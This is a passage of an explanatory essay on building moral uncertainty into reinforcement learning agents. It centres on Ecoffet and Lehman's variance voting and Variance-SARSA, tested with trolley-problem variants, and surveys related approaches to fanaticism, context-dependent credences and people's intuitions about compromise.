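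Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer the variance because it is the only measure that both arguments can support. The second argument seems stronger, since it explains why the gaps should be squared. But it assumes a kind of ignorance in which relabelling the options makes no difference, and a designer who trains an agent on one kind of dilemma knows more than that. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also defend variance voting against Lockhart's range and the Borda count in *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*.

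### Equalising within a decision or across many

A designer must also choose the set of options over which to measure the variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish narrow methods, which rescale the theories separately for each decision, from broad methods, which rescale them once across all the decisions that might arise.

Calculating σᵢ from the current decision alone would undo much of the benefit of variance voting in the trolley problem. If two actions have Q-values that differ by *g*, each lies *g*/2 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also *g*/2. The votes are therefore always +1 and −1, whether one person is at risk or a million. The agent would follow the more credible theory every time, as it does under Nash voting. When σᵢ is an average over many decisions, a larger gap produces larger votes, so the stakes can affect the agent's choice.

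Narrow methods can also produce cyclical choices. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 0.3 in one that ranks A above C above B, and 0.3 in one that ranks B above A above C. Offered two options at a time, it chooses B over A and C over B, each with 0.7 of its credence in favour, but A over C with 0.6 in favour.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour broad methods for both reasons, but admit that these are hard for people to use, since hardly anyone knows how an option compares with every other option they might face. A simulated agent has less trouble because it can estimate the average from the states it passes through.

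Ecoffet and Lehman average over the states that the agent's own policy visits, whereas Cotton-Barratt and colleagues average over the sets of options that a decision-maker might face, weighted by the probabilities she would assign before having any evidence. They chose these prior probabilities so that the scale would stay fixed as she acts and learns. If it changed, they warn, she might have to choose A while knowing that she would then wish she had chosen B.

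### Learning the votes, and the illusion of control

Variance-SARSA is the algorithm that learns the Q-values and variances. Each theory has two small neural networks, one that estimates its Q-values and one that estimates σᵢ². Training repeats the following steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws new credences at random and feeds them to all the networks.
2. In each state, the agent usually takes the action that wins the variance vote. It sometimes takes a random action to explore, at first 10% of the time and by the end of training never.
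3. For each theory, the program moves the Q-value of the action just taken towards Wᵢ + γᵢQᵢ(s′, a′), the theory's immediate score plus the discounted Q-value of the agent's next action.
4. The program moves the estimate of σᵢ² towards the variance of the theory's Q-values in the current state. The variance network receives the credences but not the state, so its best estimate is an average over the states that the agent visits with those credences.

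In the third step, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, as in the standard algorithm Sarsa. Q-learning, which is more common, instead uses the highest Q-value available in the next state. This is harmless for an agent with one reward, since the agent will want to take the action with that value. With several theories, Q-learning would calculate each theory's Q-values as if that theory alone would decide every action from the next step onwards. Ecoffet and Lehman follow earlier researchers in calling this the illusion of control.

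*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives an extreme example in which an agent can pursue either of two advisors' goals or stay put. Suppose both goals are worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Each advisor values staying put at 0.9 because it assumes the agent will pursue that advisor's goal at the next step. Staying put therefore totals 1.8, while pursuing either goal totals 1, so the agent stays put forever.

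Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate the illusion with the guard trolley problem, in which the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the large man, here its only way to stop the trolley. The total scores for the three possible outcomes are:

| | Do nothing | Lie, then push | Lie, then don't push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −X | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | 0 | −4.5 | −0.5 |

Lying without pushing serves neither theory, but agents trained with Q-learning did it in many cases. At the first step, Q-learning calculates the utilitarian value of lying as if the agent will then push, so utilitarianism appears to gain X − 1 from the lie. It calculates the deontological value as if the agent will not push, so deontology appears to lose only 0.5. At the second step, utilitarianism still has X − 1 at stake, but deontology now has 4 at stake. Utilitarianism therefore wins the first vote and loses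 the second over a wide range of credences.

With Variance-SARSA, lying has no utilitarian value unless the agent will go on to push, and if it will, the deontological penalty for lying includes the push. The agent rarely lied without pushing, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute those cases to imperfect training near the boundary between the other two outcomes. Variance voting was unstable only in this problem, where the map kept oscillating around an apparent equilibrium. Nash voting, with its usual absolute cost, was also largely immune to the illusion.

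Russell and Zimdars (2003) had already described this remedy in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They studied an agent made of subagents, each with its own reward, and a central arbitrator that adds up their Q-values. They showed that the agent reaches the best overall policy if every subagent learns with Sarsa, but not if they all use Q-learning.

### What the agent does on the tracks

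In the classic trolley problem, the variance voting agent was sensitive to the number of people on the main track even when the episode contained only one dilemma. As that number rose, the agent diverted the trolley at lower credences in utilitarianism.

A simplified calculation shows where the boundary comes from. It treats the problem as a single choice between switching and doing nothing, with X drawn uniformly from 1 to 10, as in training. The real agent makes several moves, choosing each from four options, many of which lead to the same result, so its exact thresholds will differ.

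The gap between the two options is X − 1 for utilitarianism and always 1 for deontology, and σ is about 2.6 and 0.5 respectively. The utilitarian vote for switching is therefore (X − 1)/5.2, and the deontological vote for doing nothing is 1. With equal credences, the agent switches once X exceeds about 6.2. With five people on the track, it switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.57.

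These thresholds depend on the other dilemmas in training. If X ranged from 1 to 100 instead, an evenly split agent would do nothing until about 58 people were on the track, by the same calculation. Large disasters in training raise the utilitarian σ, which makes a disaster involving ten people count for less. Any broad method has some dependence of this kind, but here whoever sets up the training environment decides, perhaps without noticing, how much weight each theory's concerns get.

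In the double trolley problem, where the agent can also push a large man, variance voting readily found the compromise that Nash voting missed. The agent switched whenever the credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X rose. The simplified calculation for five people and equal credences, now with three options, gives:

| | Push the man | Switch (harm to two people) | Do nothing (harm to five people) |
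|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian vote | 0.73 | 0.29 | −1.02 |
| Deontological vote | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Weighted total | −0.32 | 0.34 | −0.02 |

Switching is the only option that gets a positive vote from both theories. By the same calculation, it wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 31% and 80%. With ten people on the main track, the lower limit falls to about 14%.

### The doomsday option

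Variance voting does not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, so an option that the agent never takes can change what it does. Ecoffet and Lehman tested this by giving the agent in the classic trolley problem a "doomsday" action that harms many people. The action scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, far below the other two options in both cases. The agent never chose it, but in many situations where the agent had previously switched the trolley to the other track, it now did nothing.

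Doomsday widens the spread of both theories' scores, but it widens the utilitarian spread much more. In the simplified calculation, σ rises from 2.6 to about 140 for utilitarianism, and from 0.5 to about 4.5 for deontology. Most of the utilitarian voting strength goes into opposing doomsday, which leaves little for the choice of whether to switch. With five people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed to switch rises from about 0.57 to about 0.89. An agent with equal credence in the two theories would not switch even to save ten people.

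The direction of the shift depends on each theory's score for doomsday. If the deontological score were also −300, the required credence would fall to about 0.20. A designer could therefore shift the agent's choice in either direction by adjusting the score of an option that no theory favours.

Nash voting was unaffected. Its learners can work out that their rivals will not support doomsday either, so they need not spend votes opposing it. So the tactical knowledge that Ecoffet and Lehman blame for the lack of compromise seems to be an advantage here.

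An obvious fix is to delete any option that is worse than some other option according to every theory before calculating the variances. This returns the threshold to 0.57 for doomsday as tested. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that adding a third theory that favours doomsday, even with a small credence, would force the designer to bring the option back. They are right that this defeats the fix. Suppose the third theory had a credence of 0.1% and scored switching and doing nothing equally. Doomsday would still lose by a huge margin, but the threshold would jump back to about 0.89, so a trivial change in belief would have a large effect on a choice about which the new theory is neutral.

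Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest calculating the variances only from actions the current policy takes, but leave this for later work. How this is done would matter, because a deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so each theory's scores there would have zero variance.

### Pareto, and a policy that never settles

Variance voting gives up independence but satisfies the Pareto condition. Each theory's votes rank the actions in the same order as its Q-values, so if every theory prefers A to B, A gets the higher total.

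Ecoffet and Lehman make the stronger claim that the agent's whole policy is Pareto optimal, citing a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Once the σᵢ are fixed, variance voting amounts to MEC with each theory's scores divided by its σᵢ. The policy that maximises the resulting weighted sum is Pareto optimal because any policy that was better by every theory's standards would have a larger sum. Russell and Zimdars's result implies that learners using Sarsa can find this policy.

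But the σᵢ can change as the agent learns, because they depend on which states it visits. Those states depend on its policy, which depends on the σᵢ. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. An agent with equal credence in two theories reaches a fork. Theory 1 favours going left by 4 points, and Theory 2 favours going right by 4. Each path leads to one more choice between two actions, and both theories rank the same one higher. Theory 2 always scores that action 4 points above the other, while Theory 1 scores it 8 points above on the left path and 2 points above on the right.

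Theory 2's votes at the fork always have size 1. If the agent goes left, Theory 1's average variance is 10 and its votes shrink to 0.63, so the agent should go right. If the agent goes right, Theory 1's average variance is 2.5 and its votes grow to 1.26, so the agent should go left. Neither policy is stable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had warned of much the same problem when they insisted on a scale that does not change with the agent's choices.

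A policy gradient method, which gradually adjusts the probability of each action instead of always taking the one with the highest score, could in principle settle on a mixture of actions. In the invented case, if the agent went left one time in five, Theory 1's average variance would be 4 and the votes at the fork would tie.

A mixed policy would bring back some of the randomness that Ecoffet and Lehman had rejected, though in a milder form. At a stable point the agent would choose at random only among actions tied for the highest total, so it would not press a doomsday button that theories with 99.9% of the credence strongly oppose.

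## The paper's place in machine ethics

When Ecoffet and Lehman posted their paper in 2020, researchers had been building single moral theories into machines for at least fifteen years. The Utilibot project of 2005 was a design for a household robot that would maximise expected utility (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, 2025). A year later, Anderson and colleagues presented MedEth, a program that learned from ethicists' principles and advised users on medical ethics. Other programs followed versions of deontology. In 2016 Abel, MacGlashan and Littman proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions.

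In 2017, Kyle Bogosian argued for moral uncertainty in machines. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki summarise two of Bogosian's arguments in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023). One is that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate on a machine that takes one side. The other is that when opinion is widely divided, a machine built on any one theory probably has the wrong one. Takeshita and colleagues cite a survey of philosophers in which 32% favoured consequentialism (the family that includes utilitarianism), 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics, so no theory had a majority.

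Ecoffet and Lehman credit Bogosian with the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI, but say that it came without concrete algorithms or experiments. That seems slightly harsh, since Bogosian did set out a procedure, which merges comparable theories, turns bare rankings into scores with a version of the Borda count, divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation over a representative set of actions, and adds up the results weighted by credence. For a single decision, this is close to variance voting. But the procedure doesn't cover agents that act step by step, and nobody had trained such an agent under moral uncertainty. Ecoffet and Lehman addressed both gaps, and describe their work as the first to offer a concrete implementation of moral uncertainty.

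The nearest existing technique was multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent has several reward functions. It aims to find all the efficient policies, which are those that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. In the double trolley problem with five people on the main track, pushing the man, switching and doing nothing are all efficient, so a multi-objective method would return all three and leave the designer to choose. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted a principled way to make that choice.

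Credences also differ from ordinary weights on objectives. A credence is a degree of belief that a moral theory is true, and someone torn between utilitarianism and deontology may well think that only one of them is. A delivery company, by contrast, may care about both speed and fuel, and no discovery would show that only one of them mattered.

### Where the moral scores come from

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote their choice-worthiness scores by hand, which is easy when the only events are a trolley hitting people and an agent pushing someone. For realistic settings, they expected designers to need classifiers that recognise bodily harm, emotional reactions and broken laws. Later researchers used language models for this.

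Takeshita and colleagues trained three copies of the language model DeBERTa-v3 on examples about utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and combined their outputs with Bogosian's procedure, giving each theory equal weight. They report that the combined judgements correlate "to some extent" with commonsense morality. The training examples came from crowdworkers, who rated only the well-being of the person in each sentence for the utilitarian set, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. The deontological model outputs the probability that an act is permissible, which, as Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge, is not a choice-worthiness score. The model can give a white lie a very low probability of being permissible even if the lie is only a minor wrong.

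Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) present a more ambitious attempt, AMULED, in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*. An agent first learns its main task by ordinary reinforcement learning. The program then describes the agent's situation in words to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, and asks what the agent should do according to each of five moral outlooks: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. Each answer gives the available actions degrees of belief that add up to 1. A formula merges the five answers into one probability for each action, which becomes the agent's new reward. A penalty discourages the agent from moving too far from its original policy.

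The formula comes from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors and gives less weight to a sensor that conflicts with the others, because that sensor is probably faulty. Applied to moral outlooks, it reduces an outlook's influence for disagreeing with the others, which is hard to reconcile with proportional say. The outlooks' beliefs also can't reflect how much is at stake, because they add up to 1 in every situation, whether a life or a minor convenience is at issue.

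Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED in two small worlds. In the first, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk. The grid holds 11 babies, five crying and six asleep. The robot passes some of them and should soothe the crying ones without waking the others. In the second, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible and rescue trapped grandmothers by driving through their positions.

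In the milk world, the agent learned the moral task almost perfectly, but an agent with a hand-written reward did better. GPT-4o-mini sometimes sent the robot over a sleeping baby to get closer to the milk, even when another route was just as short and the model had labelled waking the baby as wrong in its output. In the driving world, an agent trained on "human" feedback rescued about 10 grandmothers and had about 4 collisions. AMULED's agent rescued more, but fewer than an agent with a hand-written reward, which changed lanes and crashed excessively. The "human" feedback came from programs that followed fixed ethical rules, and no people judged the agents' behaviour.

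These are weak tests of moral uncertainty. Dubey and colleagues decided in advance what counted as good behaviour, so the experiments mostly measure whether the language model's advice leads to that behaviour. The consequentialist outlook also led to the fewest grandmothers being rescued, which is odd because a rescue takes no time. This may be due more to GPT-4o-mini's reasoning than to consequentialism.

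Ecoffet and Lehman called for experiments in richer domains and suggested adding moral scores to existing video games, for example for the welfare and rights of non-player characters. In Dubey and colleagues' experiments, the agent receives only eight numbers in the milk world and six in the driving world, though they describe these environments as complex and high-dimensional. They compared their formula with a majority vote, an average and a maximum, but not with Nash voting or variance voting.

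Another response is to do without scores. In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) argues that teaching ethics through rewards tends to favour consequentialism, because it judges actions by numbers attached to their outcomes. Dargasz's agent delivers packages across a bridge and learns rules from a moral judge's corrections. It learns, for example, that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and it learns which duty comes first when two conflict. Dargasz's objection to rewards also applies to Ecoffet and Lehman, since their version of deontology adds up penalties over time. Their deontologist would tell one lie to avoid having to tell two, which many real deontologists would refuse to do.

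### Fanaticism when theories share a scale

Ecoffet and Lehman assumed that theories such as utilitarianism and deontology have no common scale. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, assume they do and find that even then, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is vulnerable to fanaticism, in which a theory with very little credence determines the decision because its scores are enormous.

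In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning building can deal with only one of two rooms. It can see one collapsed person in the right room. Four people live in the left room, and there is a 50% chance they are home, so going left saves two people on average. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in a deontological theory that treats leaving someone in plain danger as a very serious wrong.

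| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology (credence 0.01) | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Total under MEC | −100.99 | −11.98 |

MEC sends the robot to the right, against the theory in which it has 99% credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that this can happen with any initial set of theories and options. A designer can always add theories that determine the ranking by themselves, however small their total credence, if the gaps between their scores are large enough.

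Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements. The trimmed mean discards the lowest and highest scores for each action, up to a fixed share of the credence at each end, and then takes the weighted average. With a share of 10%, it discards deontology's scores for both rooms, leaving −1 against −2, and the robot goes left. This rule resists fanatical theories only if their combined credence is at most 10%. The weighted median uses the score that has at most half the credence above it and at most half below. It also sends the robot left, and they prove that it is never fanatical.

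Szabo and colleagues admit that the median has a serious drawback. Any theory with a credence above 0.5 always wins, however much is at stake for the others. With two theories and unequal credences, the median therefore behaves just like Nash voting in a single trolley problem. They suspect that the best rule is a compromise with moderate trimming.

The median also needs a common zero point across theories, whereas MEC needs only a common unit, because adding a constant to all of one theory's scores changes every option's total equally. Suppose three equally credible theories score one action at 0, 1 and 5 and another at 0, 2 and 3. The medians are 1 and 2, so the second action wins. Adding 10 to both of the first theory's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the medians become 5 and 3, and the first action wins. For anyone who shares Ecoffet and Lehman's doubts about common units,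 this makes the median harder to accept than MEC, the rule it replaces.

Variance voting would follow the more credible theory and send the robot left if it measured the spread over only this decision. Szabo and colleagues reject this solution in principle. They argue that deontology's numbers are larger because more is at stake under that theory, and that rescaling would discard this information.

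Even when variance voting averages over many decisions, a theory with a small credence can win. Suppose utilitarianism always assigns the same difference in value to two options, while deontology values them equally except in one state out of every 10,000. Deontology's σ is then so small that its vote in that state has size 100. Even with a credence of 0.01, it wins by 1 to 0.99. This is less worrying than fanaticism under MEC, since deontology wins only in the rare state where it values the options differently, but that choice could be important.

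### Comparing policies by argument

Kolker and colleagues use hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, instead of adding up scores from different theories. It judges a decision by whether one could defend it afterwards, however things turned out. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it chooses the drug, it has nothing to regret even if the research fails, because the risk was worth taking, whereas if it chooses the beauty product, it can regret missing the chance to save lives.

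Their planner first finds the efficient policies and lists every way each could turn out. An outcome is open to objection under a moral theory if another policy could have led to something better by that theory's standards and was expected to do so beforehand. The planner counts the objections to each outcome, multiplies this number by the outcome's probability and picks the policy with the lowest total. The designer ranks the theories, with ties allowed, instead of giving them credences. If a higher-ranked theory favours a policy, objections to that policy under lower-ranked theories don't count.

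In the test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step, and Carla has a 10% chance. When Hal's and Carla's welfare rank equally, the planner chooses theft, with an objection score of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing raises the score to 0.237, but Hal still steals. If Carla's welfare ranks above Hal's, no risk to her is acceptable, so Hal must wait at home.

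The planner compares each theory's scores only with one another, so multiplying them all by ten changes nothing. But this also means it does not account for how much is at stake. In the classic trolley problem with equally ranked theories, switching and doing nothing would each face one objection, so they would tie whether two people or ten were on the track. The method can also take a lot of computation, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially. The test problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

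### Credences that depend on the context

In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, the credences stay the same throughout an episode. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should depend on the situation, and even on the action being considered. For example, a robot with little time or computing power may predict consequences badly, which they see as a reason for it to rely less on utilitarianism.

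They return to the firefighting robot, now in a hospital in a country under blockade. The left room holds scarce insulin and the right room an unconscious patient. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences. Act utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and two-level utilitarianism scores them 4 and 3, so both favour the left room.

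The robot's calculations are unreliable, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence behind any score that depends on them by 0.1, then rescale the credences to sum to 1. For the left room, both scores depend on calculation, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism uses a simple rule to save lives, so its credence rises to about 0.87 and that of act utilitarianism falls to about 0.13. The left room's total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room's is 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 ≈ 2.61. The robot therefore goes right, although both theories give the left room a higher score.

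This violates the weak Pareto principle. Szabo and Modgil prove that such cases arise for a broad class of rules, including MEC, when the context can freely change the credences for each action. They see this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. As they tell it, women applying to the University of California, Berkeley had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. Similarly, the left room in the hospital does better under each theory, but more of its weight falls on the theory that gives low scores.

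Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not a real problem. The analogy with admission rates is less reassuring than they suggest, because the reversal depends on where each theory sets its zero point. Adding 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores doesn't change its preferences, but the left room then gets 4 and the right room 3, so the robot goes left. Admission rates can't be shifted this way, because 0% means the same in every department.

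It is also unclear whether credence is the right thing to adjust. A robot that cannot predict how long the blockade will last is uncertain about a fact. It could account for that within utilitarianism by giving the insulin a lower expected value, without lowering its credence in the theory.

### Which compromises people accept

None of these rules comes with evidence that people would accept its results. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, provide some for a related choice, between adding up gains and multiplying them as Nash bargaining does. They asked adults in the United States which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three groups. In one example, with groups of equal size, each proposal reduces the cost of a medical visit by these amounts in dollars:

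| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal one | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal two and the product favours proposal three, under which no group does badly. Across 18 scenarios where the two rules disagreed, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum, while guessing would have produced about 72 for each. When participants also had charts, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product. The preference was strong even with a chart designed to make the sum easy to see. The charts mattered because people struggled with bare numbers, getting only 56 of 132 answers right in scenarios where both rules agreed, little better than the 44 expected from guessing.

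This gives some support to bargaining, but it does not bear directly on Nash voting, which does not multiply gains. It may count slightly against variance voting. If we treat the three groups as equally credible theories and measure the spread over these three proposals alone, variance voting picks proposal two, by about 0.35 to 0.24. However, the participants were dividing benefits between groups of people, and it is not obvious that moral theories deserve the same kind of fairness, since a theory that loses every vote is not harmed the way a patient who gets almost nothing is.

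The two rules also often agree. Moore and colleagues estimate that the rules would disagree in about 15% of cases in a large collection of everyday moral dilemmas, but only 0.7% of cases based on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom self-driving cars should spare.
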